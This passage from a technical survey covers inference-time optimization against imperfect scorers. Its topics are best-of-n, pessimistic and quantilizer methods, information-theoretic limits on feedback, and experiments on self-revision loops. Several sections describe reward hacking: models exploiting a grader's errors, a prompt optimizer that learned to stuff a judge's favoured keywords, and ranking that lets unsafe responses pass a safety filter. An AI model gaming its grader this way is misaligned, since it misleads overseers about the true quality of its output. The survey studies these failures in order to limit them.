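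The same reasoning explains why best-of-n gets worse. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average error on the winning drafts to ε times √(n²/(2n−1)). The fraction under the root is the largest coverage coefficient that best-of-n can have, and it follows from Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence, a related measure of drift. The factor is 5.7 for 64 drafts and 71 for 10,000. Suppose the grader gives full marks to one worthless letter that has a probability of one in 10,000, and scores all others correctly. Its typical error is only 0.01, but if nothing else gets full marks, best-of-64 returns the worthless letter 0.6% of the time and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

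The operator has to draw enough drafts to find a good one, but not so many that the scorer's errors determine which one is chosen. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can do as well as any method if n is well chosen and no output is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the better model as under the base model. If only the average ratio between these likelihoods is limited, some of the better model's outputs may be extremely rare under the base model. Finding them takes so many drafts that best-of-n also finds the scorer's worst errors.

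Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the chi-squared divergence instead of relying on a well-chosen n. It multiplies each output's base probability by

$$\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where r̂ is the proxy score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the cut-off λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, the algorithm estimates λ from a batch of drafts and then accepts or rejects drafts at random in these proportions. If scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and β = 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8. A draft that scores 0.9 becomes five times as likely and a perfect score ten times. Further drafts make the estimate of λ more accurate, but they do not raise the limit of ten.

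Huang and colleagues prove that the pessimistic method achieves the best possible guarantee in their setting and does not deteriorate as n grows. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while accuracy with the pessimistic method levelled off.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) disputes the earlier paper's conclusion that best-of-n is inferior. Block worked on both papers. Sriraman and Block point out that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the pessimistic method, or needed fewer drafts. They attribute the gap between theory and practice to the theory's measures. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which draft wins. Reward models also usually learn from comparisons between pairs of outputs,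 which may not determine a meaningful numerical quality.

They therefore measure success by the win rate against a random base draft, judged by true quality, with ties counting as half. They measure error by how often the scorer misjudges which of two random outputs is better. With these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than their own variant.

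The relevant result depends on what an operator wants to avoid. Win rate is a sensible measure for style, where nobody can say how many points better one letter is than another. But it counts a slightly clumsy letter and a letter with a forged degree as equal losses. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a low rate of misjudged pairs does not guarantee a good average true score.

Both papers agree that best-of-n eventually exploits the scorer's errors if n keeps growing. Sriraman and Block's remedy is a penalty on the amount of probability that exceeds M times the base model's:

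$$\mathcal{E}_M(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_y\max\big(0,\,Q(y)-M\,P(y)\big).$$

This quantity is zero when no output becomes more than M times as likely, so it is a softer version of a limit on the largest probability ratio. The variant provably keeps the optimal win rate and does not deteriorate as n grows.

When a scorer guides a text step by step, its errors also determine how much computation the search needs. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, study a method that writes many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones. The scorer has to estimate how well each partial answer will turn out, and its estimates at successive steps should agree. If they disagree by a factor of 1.1 at every step, the discrepancy over 100 steps can reach a factor of nearly 14,000, compared with less than 2.8 if they disagree by a factor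 of 1.01. Zhu and Lu prove that over T steps, the computation grows only polynomially with T if the errors are of order 1/T, but can grow exponentially if they are larger.

### Experiments with imperfect scorers

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained reward models to imitate a "gold" scorer that stood in for human judgment, and then optimized against those models. The gold score rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Recent experiments reproduce this pattern and show how much it depends on the scorer.

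In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write up to 512 answers to each problem. A reward model picked one, and true quality was whether its final answer was correct. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers and fell to 71.5% at 512.

Yu and colleagues' correction, called *caution*, lowers the score of unusual answers. The reward model converts each answer into internal numerical features before scoring it. They trained a second network to predict these features for the language model's typical answers. A poor prediction suggests that an answer is unlike those on which the reward model is reliable, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from its score. Training the second network required no correct answers or human ratings.

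| Problems | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The first number in each cell is the best accuracy at any number of drafts, and the second is the accuracy at 512. Every method in the table chooses one of 512 drafts at the end, so the selection carries at most nine bits and the KL divergence is at most 5.2 nats. Within those limits, accuracy on BigBench-Hard ranged from 1.7% to 22.1%.

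Caution alone, which favors typical answers, beat the weak reward model on all three sets, and adding the reward model's score made the result worse on two of them. The choice of features also mattered. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues tried predicting the output of a random network instead, and accuracy at 512 drafts never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. The second network also worked on unfamiliar tasks, since it had trained only on GSM8K problems. However, all these results come from one small language model.

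A safety filter can have a similar weakness. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a system that discards drafts a learned filter classifies as unsafe and keeps the remaining draft that a reward model scores highest. Even a good filter lets some unsafe drafts through. If the reward model gives those drafts high scores, drawing more drafts makes it more likely that one of them is selected.

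The experiment used 714 harmful requests from standard safety tests, with 256 responses to each from the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, a reward model called Beaver ranked them, and a separate classifier judged whether the top-ranked response was unsafe. The unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one response to 13.4% with 256. When a newer reward model, Skywork, replaced Beaver, the share fell to 6.8%. The responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same, so only the ranking can explain the difference.

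An unsafe response can win because no safe response passed the filter, or because it outscored all the safe ones. With 256 drafts, the first case accounted for 1.6% of outputs under both reward models. The second accounted for 11.7% under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. The separate classifier also makes mistakes, so these percentages are approximate rates of harm.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a version of the pessimistic method on the responses that passed the filter. It kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level when Beaver ranked them. With Skywork, though, the share was 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-n, because limiting drift reduces a good scorer's influence as much as a bad one's.

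Their guarantee for limited drift is also fairly weak. If a fraction κ of the responses that pass the filter are unsafe, and C is the coverage coefficient of the final distribution relative to those responses, the unsafe share of the output is at most κ + √((C−1)κ(1−κ)). With κ = 1% and C = 10, this allows up to 31% of the output to be unsafe. If no response can become more than ten times as likely, the limit is 10%. These results assume independent drafts. Wachi and colleagues suspect that systems that revise their drafts in response to scores could amplify the filter's errors more, but leave the question open.

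### Quantilizers

An operator who doesn't know where the scorer is wrong can look for a guarantee that holds for any scorer. Jessica Taylor proposed one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. A *quantilizer* ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the main result: the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of using the base distribution.

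A quantilizer gives the same distribution as redrawing from the base model until a draft reaches a threshold score, where q is the fraction of the base model's drafts that reach it. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base model, so the average of any measure of harm that is never negative can grow by at most that factor. If one letter in 10,000 from the base model claims a false degree, a quantilizer with q = 1% produces such a letter at most 1% of the time, even if the grader gives those letters the highest scores.

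Best-of-n satisfies the same inequality with n in place of 1/q, but the quantilizer scores higher with the same guarantee. With q = 1/64, its outputs average the 99.2nd percentile of the proxy score, while those of best-of-64 average the 98.5th. Taylor showed that no method with the same guarantee can score higher than the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence is also higher, at 4.16 nats against 3.17, so a limit on KL divergence would penalize it even though it scores higher with the same protection against rare outputs.

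A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw 6,400 drafts and pick one at random from the top 100. Drawing 64,000 and picking one at random from the top 1,000 would approximate it more closely without weakening the guarantee. With ordinary best-of-n, drawing ten times as many drafts would let the probability of a false degree grow ten times as much.

The guarantee is useful only if the base model is safe enough that 1/q times its expected cost is still acceptable. If 2% of the base model's letters contain a false degree, a quantilizer with q = 1% provides no guarantee against false degrees. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe even if nobody knows which one is rotten, but only because most of the heap is sound. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted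 base distribution would come from.

Taylor originally suggested weighting actions by how likely a person would be to take them. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust that choice. People may forget to mention some failures when they specify a goal, but they are unlikely to omit the mistakes they often make. This reasoning may not apply to a language model's drafts, because the model may have learned to exaggerate from the letters in its training data, or may already have learned which phrases graders reward.

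The cost also has to be non-negative. If some letters do harm and others do good, the two can cancel out in the base model's average. An average cost of zero then doesn't limit the harm when a quantilizer selects mostly harmful letters.

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a model makes a series of choices. If a model picks from the top eighth of its options in each of 20 rounds, a particular sequence can become 8²⁰ times as likely as under the base model. This is a 60-bit increase, the same as for 20 rounds of best-of-eight. To be safe, the base model would then need a probability of producing a harmful sequence no higher than about one in a billion billion.

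## How many bits a good output needs, and how many feedback supplies

If the blind run produces a certain kind of letter with probability p, the guessing argument implies that the real loop needs at least log₂(1/p) bits of feedback to produce that kind every time. A letter as good as the best 1% of blind letters needs at least 6.6 bits, and a one-in-a-million letter needs at least about 20. A cap on feedback therefore limits the loop only if the feedback supplies fewer bits than this minimum.

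### Learning from marks alone

The usual model of learning from scores is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, plays one per round and sees only what that machine pays. An applicant is in the same position if they submit one of K versions of a letter each day and see only its mark. *Regret* is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option in every round. If the best version averages 0.8 and the applicant's choices average 0.6 over 100 days, the regret is 20.

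A common strategy is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. In each round, the player draws a possible set of payouts at random from their current beliefs and picks the option that would be best if those payouts were the true ones. The more likely an option seems to be the best, the more often the player tries it.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measured how much regret a player pays for information. Their *information ratio* for a round is

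$$\Gamma=\frac{(\text{expected regret in the round})^2}{\text{information gained about which option is best}}.$$

Squaring makes sense because the number of trials needed to tell two options apart is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between their average marks. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the loss incurred for each bit learned about the best option.

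A bound on total regret follows quickly. The regret in a round is the square root of Γ times the information gained. Over all rounds, the information gained cannot exceed H, the entropy of the best option under the player's initial beliefs. For a given total, the regret is largest when the gains are spread evenly over the T rounds, so if Γ never exceeds some value,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\Gamma\,H\,T}.$$

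Suppose there are 1,024 versions of the letter, all equally likely to be the best. H is then 10 bits, or 6.9 nats, the unit used in the formula. If each version's mark is unrelated to the others, Γ for Thompson sampling can be as high as K/2 = 512. The bound on total loss over 1,000 rounds is then 1,884, which is uninformative because marks between 0 and 1 already limit the loss to 1,000. But suppose the versions are the combinations of ten yes/no features, and each version's average mark is a weighted sum of its features. Then Γ is at most 10/2 = 5, because each mark gives information about many other versions, and the bound falls to 186. Without that structure, the bound would guarantee the same average loss only after about 100 times as many rounds.

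Both cases require 10 bits of information, but feedback supplies them at very different rates. Prior knowledge also reduces the number of bits needed. If the player is 90% sure which version is best and considers the others equally likely, H is 1.5 bits, and the bound for the ten-feature case falls from 186 to 71.

The player may not have to identify the best option, either. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that when options resemble one another, approximate knowledge of the truth is enough for low regret and takes far fewer bits. This seems the more realistic case for a cover letter, since hundreds of wordings would work about equally well.

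### What happens with too few bits

Fano's inequality, which Cao applied to human feedback, has a short derivation. Suppose one of K equally likely options is the target, and the player has I bits of information about it on average. The remaining uncertainty is log₂K − I bits. Now suppose someone tells the player whether their guess is right, which takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, naming the target takes at most another log₂K bits. The two together must cover the remaining uncertainty, so

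$$\log_2 K-I\;\le\;1+P(\text{error})\,\log_2 K,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\text{error})\;\ge\;1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 K}.$$

With 1,024 options and an average limit of 3 bits, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 4/10, or 60%, as in the earlier comparison of average and maximum limits. The stricter limit of eight possible messages raised that minimum to over 99%. If every wrong choice costs one point, the regret over 100 rounds would be at least 60 points under the average limit and more than 99 under the stricter one.

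*Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming* (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010) uses Fano's inequality in a similar way for algorithms that search for the minimum of an unknown function. The algorithm can choose each query based on earlier answers, but it still has to gather enough information about the function to find the minimum.

Information can also come from outside the game, as a hint that costs no regret. Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024), in *On Bits and Bandits*, asked how much regret such bits can save. For K options, T rounds and at most R bits of accumulated information, they give these bounds, which leave out constant factors:

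| Case | Regret |
|---|---|
| Any strategy, on the worst problem | at least √(KT · log K / R) |
| Thompson sampling | at most log K · √(KT / R) |
| No information at all (R = 0) | grows in proportion to T |

When R is log₂K bits, enough to name the best of K options, the lower bound is √(KT), the standard result for bandits. With a quarter as many bits, the bound doubles.

The upper bound can't be right as stated, though. Suppose one of 1,024 options always pays one point, the rest pay nothing, and the player gets only 3 bits of information about which one pays. By Fano's inequality, the player is wrong at least 60% of the time, however long the game lasts. Over a million rounds, regret is therefore at least 600,000, but the upper bound, with the constant from its proof, gives about 131,000. The proof mistakenly uses R, the total information over all rounds, in place of the information gained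 in a single round. The lower bound is consistent with this example but loose, because regret grows in proportion to T rather than √T when R is well below log₂K.

Regret also counts every draft, while the applicant submits only the last one, so regret isn't quite what the operator of a revision loop cares about. Fano's inequality and the guessing argument are better tools here because they apply directly to the final draft.

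### Spending bits on questions

Shufaro and colleagues also applied the idea to choosing between a small and a large language model for each of 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many subjects. A correct answer earned one point, and each use of the large model subtracted 0.1 points. For each question, they calculated the KL divergence between the small model's probabilities for the four answers and equal probabilities, then chose the model by comparing this number with a threshold. They compared this method with sending the same share of questions to the large model at random. The table gives the regret with Mixtral 8x7B as the large model.

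| Small model | Share sent to the large model | Random choice | Choice by bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38.7 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 30.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 50% | 44.5 | 38 |
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 35.6 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 50% | 44.0 | 35.0 |
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 34.0 | 27.0 |

Choosing by bits did better in every row, though the results were almost the same at a 50% share (40 against 40.4) when Mistral was the small model and the similarly sized Gemma 7B was the large one.

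This is weak support for the theory. Always using the large model gave a regret of only 18.2 in the comparison with Mistral and 22 in the one with Gemma 2B, so the rule helps only when use of the large model is limited. The rule is also puzzling because, as the paper describes it, questions with a high divergence go to the large model, even though a high divergence means that the small model is already confident. The experiment shows that a crude measure of information can guide where to use a limited number of queries, but it doesn't test how regret depends on R.

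### Partial success and noisy marks

Fano's inequality treats every miss as a total failure, whereas a letter can be mostly right. Kim (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization*, derives a limit that allows for partial success. Kim's subject is training in which each gradient, the signal for how to adjust the weights, arrives as a message of B bits. But the argument for this limit works for any feedback. If there are d independent yes/no settings, each equally likely to be right either way, and T messages of B bits leave a fraction p of them wrong on average, then

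$$TB\;\ge\;d\,\big(1-h(p)\big),$$

where h(p) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability p.

Suppose a grader has a preference on each of 100 points of style. Without feedback, the model gets 50 wrong on average. Reducing that average to 11 takes at least 50 bits of feedback, and reducing it to one takes at least 92. Ten pass/fail verdicts cannot bring the average below about 32. So a little feedback still allows a real improvement, even though the chance of matching all 100 preferences stays negligible.

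A message often supplies much less information than its length suggests, because marks are noisy. Raginsky and Rakhlin give the example of finding an unknown number θ between 0 and 1 by asking for the height and slope of the curve ½(x − θ)² at chosen points. Without noise, one query at zero is enough, because the slope there is exactly −θ. With noise of variance σ², the number of queries grows in proportion to σ²/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall. They also show that, for many such methods, each answer reveals less as the search approaches the minimum, because the useful signal shrinks relative to the noise.

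A bandit simulation by Shufaro and colleagues shows how much less information feedback can supply than its format allows. Each of eight options gave either one point or nothing. Seven gave a point 45% of the time, and one did so 55% of the time. Identifying the best option takes 3 bits. Each result is a yes/no message, which can carry up to 1 bit, but it reveals at most 0.007 bits about which option is best, so even a perfectly efficient player needs more than 400 rounds. The algorithms that gathered information faster had lower regret.

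The discount doesn't apply to a grader whose errors are consistent. If an automatic grader always gives the same letter the same mark, its errors are noise about the letter's quality but reliable information about the grader, and a model optimizing for the mark can use all of that information.

### From a verdict to a demonstration

Written feedback can supply more bits than a single score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives the example of two critiques, one calling a response redundant but correct and the other calling a response compact but full of typos. Both might become a score of 0.8. *STRIDE* (2026) calls this an information bottleneck, since solutions with quite different errors can receive the same score, which doesn't show the model where or why it went wrong.

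Scores limit optimization more because of how people use them than because of how much information a number can hold. A score with six decimal places could identify one of a million critiques if the scorer and the model had agreed which number stands for which critique. Ordinary scores only rank outputs, so the model has to work out the reasons by trial and error.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) worked out how much faster a model can learn when the feedback includes the reasons, in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their set-up, the learner never sees the reward. It has a collection of hypotheses, each a description of the task that determines both the rewards and the feedback. It also has a *verifier* that checks whether a hypothesis fits a given piece of feedback. Like a unit test, the verifier can rule out a hypothesis but never prove one.

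Their measure of difficulty is the *transfer eluder dimension*, the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which each one could still teach the learner something. An attempt can teach the learner something if two hypotheses fit the feedback on all earlier attempts about equally well but disagree by more than some tolerance ε about its reward. When the dimension is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine the rewards of every possible attempt.

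Xu and colleagues apply this to a solution with L steps, where each step is one of S choices and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. Six steps with ten choices each give a million possible solutions, so specifying one takes 19.9 bits. The second and third columns of the table follow their results, ignoring constant factors. The last two columns assume a learner that starts with no information about which choices are right and searches as efficiently as possible.

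| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension | With 6 steps and 10 choices | Average bits in the first message | Chance of the right solution after ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | S^L | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.001% |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Position and correction of the first wrong step | L | 6 | 3.7 | 100% |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | 19.9 | 100% |

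A pass/fail verdict can carry one bit, but here it carries almost nothing because failure is nearly certain. The learner can use ten verdicts to test ten solutions and then submit an eleventh untested, so its chance of success is 11 in a million. This equals the upper limit from the guessing argument, since a loop that stops at the first pass has 11 possible transcripts.

If feedback locates the first error, the learner can solve the steps one at a time, and it fails 27 times on average, compared with about 500,000 when it receives only verdicts. If the feedback also corrects the error, the learner fails only once on each step it doesn't guess correctly, which is nine steps in ten, so the average falls to 5.4 failed attempts. At 3.7 bits each, 5.4 corrections supply the full 19.9 bits required.

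The total number of bits is the same for every kind of feedback. If the learner follows a fixed plan until it succeeds, each of the million possible solutions leads to a different transcript, whatever form the feedback takes. Richer feedback delivers the same 20 bits in fewer rounds. A limit on the number of rounds therefore constrains the learner very little unless the content of each message is also limited.

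The 20-bit figure also depends on how much the learner already knows. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem on its first attempt 53% of the time, so it needs less than one more bit of information to be certain of success.

Xu and colleagues also show that learning from feedback is never harder than learning from rewards, as measured by the dimension, if the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses at least as well as their rewards would. They give an algorithm, HELiX, whose regret grows at most in proportion to T^¾ and to the square root of the dimension, apart from factors for the size of the hypothesis collection. However, a problem can be easier than its dimension suggests. If the feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner needs only one message. Xu and colleagues suggest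 that a measure based on how much information the feedback carries about the best action might close this gap.

### How much of the supply reaches the output

Experiments with language models support the view that the content of feedback matters more than its length. Yen and colleagues tested models on specialist reasoning tasks and measured how many of the requirements failed in a model's first attempt were met in its best later one. The figures combine results from five models on 30 tasks each.

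| What the model received between attempts | Failed requirements fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier attempts and a verdict of failure | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the marking scheme | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen the marking scheme | 73.8% |

Both kinds of critique are written text, so counting tokens would assign many bits to each. But the critic without the marking scheme had no inside information about the grader, and revising with its critiques did no better than making fresh attempts. Most of the benefit of critiques in these tasks therefore seems to come from learning what the grader rewards, which is the same information a model would need to exploit the grader.

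In one case, retrying with bare verdicts helped even though the verdicts could not have supplied the missing information. On two programming benchmarks, Yen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the problems within five tries when it saw its failed programs and was told that they had failed than when it made five independent attempts. For two weaker models, the difference was at most 3.3 points. The loop stops at the first success, so every verdict that the model reads before a new attempt is a failure. Telling the model that every attempt had failed, without testing any, would lead to the same attempts up to the first success. Sonnet's gain must therefore come from re-examining its own code.

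Models also often don't use all the feedback they receive. In the same programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed. Yen and colleagues had another model judge 842 revisions across four sets of tasks. It judged that 44% addressed all the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. Even revisions that addressed all the feedback often failed, because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met.

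Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, found an even larger gap between kinds of feedback. They took a small Qwen model already trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning and collected the questions it still got wrong in all four attempts, about 29% of the training set. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model corrected 7.1% of these questions. It corrected 6.9% when also given the right final answer, and 55% when given a step-by-step critique, although only 60% of the critiques were valid.

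The final answer supplies at least several bits, and it is what a grader would check. Yet supplying it made no difference, presumably because the model couldn't work back from the answer to the reasoning. The number of bits supplied only limits how much a model can gain from them, and a weak model may gain far less.

Some of the shortfall may be due to the method used. Xu and colleagues tested HELiX on the games Battleship and Minesweeper with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In HELiX, the model proposes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and scores possible moves under each. It generally earned more points this way than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, from the same kind of feedback. A cap that relied on models using feedback badly would therefore weaken as the models and the software around them improved.

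### The bits in a written critique

Suppose the grader now writes a 300-token critique, about two paragraphs. There is no standard figure for how many bits it carries, because that depends on how well the guesser can predict the text. The table gives a range of estimates and, for each, the largest factor by which one critique could raise an event's probability under the guessing argument.

| Way of counting | Bits | Largest factor allowed |
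|---|---|---|
| Any string of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 4,983 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| 3 bits per token | 900 | about 10²⁷¹ |
| 1 bit per token | 300 | about 10⁹⁰ |
| Five points, each from a list of 1,000 | 50 | about 10¹⁵ |
| One of eight standard comments | 3 | 8 |

Ord's rough figure for most of pre-training is three bits per token. One bit per token would require a very good guesser, and it would still allow an event with a blind probability of one in 10⁹⁰ to become certain, and no operator could show that a bad outcome is that unlikely.

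Counting words overstates the danger, because much of a critique's surprisal is in its phrasing. "The second paragraph is too long" and "consider trimming paragraph two" have the same content. If the critic chooses what to say and then words it independently of the grader's preferences, the phrasing adds no information about those preferences. Maximal leakage, the measure Esposito and colleagues use, then counts only the different possible contents. The matching blind run would use critiques that make randomly chosen points in natural language.

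The fourth row uses this reasoning. It assumes that a two-paragraph critique makes five points from a list of 1,000, which is a modest number for that length. Those points supply 50 bits, more than the 20 needed for a one-in-a-million letter, and three rounds of such critiques would supply 150. The estimate also assumes that the critic doesn't use its phrasing to convey anything extra, which is hard to check.

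For a loop with free-form critiques, the guessing bound is correct but useless in practice. It becomes informative if the operator restricts the critic to a short list of standard comments. If the critic picks one of eight comments each round, ten rounds allow 30 bits, which is too many to protect against one-in-a-million events. Three rounds allow nine bits, which can raise an event's probability by at most a factor of 512. This restriction slows improvement, as the comparison between verdicts and corrections shows.

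### A model that already knows the scorer

The results showing that bits are needed all assume that the model starts out ignorant. For example, the claim by Shufaro and colleagues that regret grows in proportion to T without information concerns the worst case, in which the model has no idea which option is best. Russo and Van Roy's bound implies that regret goes to zero as the initial uncertainty about the best option goes to zero, so a model with no uncertainty needs no feedback.

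In bandit theory this is desirable, because the reward is by definition what the player wants. In a revision loop, however, the reward is the proxy score, so a model with low regret raises the grader's mark efficiently, whether by improving the letter or by exploiting the grader's flaws. A model that already knows of such a flaw can exploit it in the blind run too, so it needs no feedback to find it.

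The theory also averages over problems drawn from the model's initial beliefs, so it gives no guarantee for a model that is confidently wrong about what the grader rewards. Such a model might need more feedback than its uncertainty suggests.

Limiting feedback could even favour the flaws over real quality. Many graders may share a weakness for length or flattery, which a model can learn about in training, but what one employer wants from one applicant is more specific. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely possibilities for which parts of the applicant's experience matter. Finding the right one takes 10 bits. If the grader can send only one of eight messages, the model will emphasize the right experience at most 0.8% of the time, but it can stuff the letter with keywords every time.

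## Whether outputs drift when no outside information arrives

A model that already knows a grader's weaknesses may need only another revision to exploit them. Experiments can measure this drift by running the revision loop with feedback that contains no new information, such as the model's own opinion, a fixed instruction or a coin toss.

### A model that marks its own essays

In the 2024 essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, the same model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) played both author and judge. The team started with 23 human-written college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge gave comments and marks from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote the essay in response. Both roles had the same marking scheme, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Three human raters then marked each version by the same scheme, and no rater saw two versions from the same run.

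With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only category in which both sets of marks kept rising. GPT-4's marks as a judge were also too high, but the human marks for its essays rose in the later rounds.

A second GPT-3.5 judge marked each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The model and the essays were the same, so seeing the history must have made the first judge more generous. The gap between the first judge's marks and the human ones therefore came at least partly from a change in how it scored, not only from essays that exploited fixed flaws in its scoring.

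Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The judge's marks diverged from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. They suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the marking scheme in the same way. With only 23 essays per setting, though, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

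The judge and the author were both GPT-3.5, with different instructions. In a blind run, GPT-3.5 would guess the judge's comments using the judge's own instructions and history. The guesses would have the same probabilities as the real comments, so the blind run would produce the same distribution of essays. The cap on drift relative to this blind run is therefore zero bits, whereas counting the judge's words would give hundreds or thousands. The zero-bit cap is correct even though the essays changed over five rounds and the last rewrite made them worse by human standards, because the same changes would be equally likely in the blind run.

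Something similar happens when the judge is a separate model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that edits prompts to raise a judge model's scores. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the system began every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. This system had to learn the judge's preferences from feedback, whereas in the essay experiment the preferences were the author model's own.

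### Twelve rounds of the same instruction

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, removed the judge from the loop. They gave four models 50 tasks in each of three areas: research ideas, programming and mathematics. After the first round, a model saw only its previous output and a fixed instruction, such as "improve it". This continued for twelve rounds. The instruction did not depend on what the model had written, so only one feedback transcript was possible, and it carried zero bits.

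The outputs changed a great deal even without outside information. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 had to propose a research idea about ocean currents and then make it "more novel and surprising" in every round. The first version used swarms of small sensors that follow the currents and draw energy from their surroundings. The second used engineered microbes, and the third used quantum-entangled organisms that form an ocean-wide mind. By the twelfth, the model was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A separate model later rated the ideas' feasibility at 5 out of 10 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 from the third onward.

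That instruction asked for novelty, so a change in that direction is expected. Vaguer instructions also had large effects. When Javaji and colleagues told Claude only to refine its code or make it better, its programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. Claude's first versions passed the tests on up to 90% of tasks, but pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth round. They may have fallen partly because the model could no longer see the original task.

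In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude. The best instruction was to explain each step in more detail, which brought Llama to 82%. That is surprisingly high for such a small model on olympiad-level problems, and the language model that graded the answers may have been too lenient. Individual runs could also get worse. On one problem, Claude found the correct answer in the third round, kept it until the sixth, and then returned to its earlier wrong answer for the remaining six rounds.

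### A study in which self-revision fails

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models revise their answers. Each person or model answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and decided whether to keep it. The three tasks were guessing the rating from 1 to 10 that a film reviewer gave, based on the review; picking which of four explanations matched a given answer to a mathematics problem; and reasoning about the order of events.

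Some revised answers will be better than the first ones by luck. To control for this, Tao and colleagues had each model answer again without seeing its first answer. They repeated both conditions ten times.

| Model | Error on film ratings, fresh → revised | Accuracy on explanations, fresh → revised | Accuracy on events, fresh → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.75 → 1.88 | 73.8% → 74.2% | 47.1% → 47.5% |
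| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.97 → 2.24 | 76.7% → 76.2% | 49.4% → 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.05 | 82.9% → 80.9% | 53.0% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.74 → 2.01 | 79.4% → 79.2% | 52.6% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.81 → 1.96 | 95.7% → 95.4% | 54.0% → 53.6% |

The error is the average squared difference from the true rating, so lower is better. Revision made every model worse at film ratings and had little effect on the other tasks. Tao and colleagues' table shows a significant improvement for Claude on the order of events, although they report no significant improvement in any case. The newer GPT-5.2 also fell from 84.2% to 83.1% on the explanations after revising. Part of the harm on film ratings came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

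People improved on all three tasks. Their average error on film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00, and their accuracy on the explanations rose from 83% to 88%.

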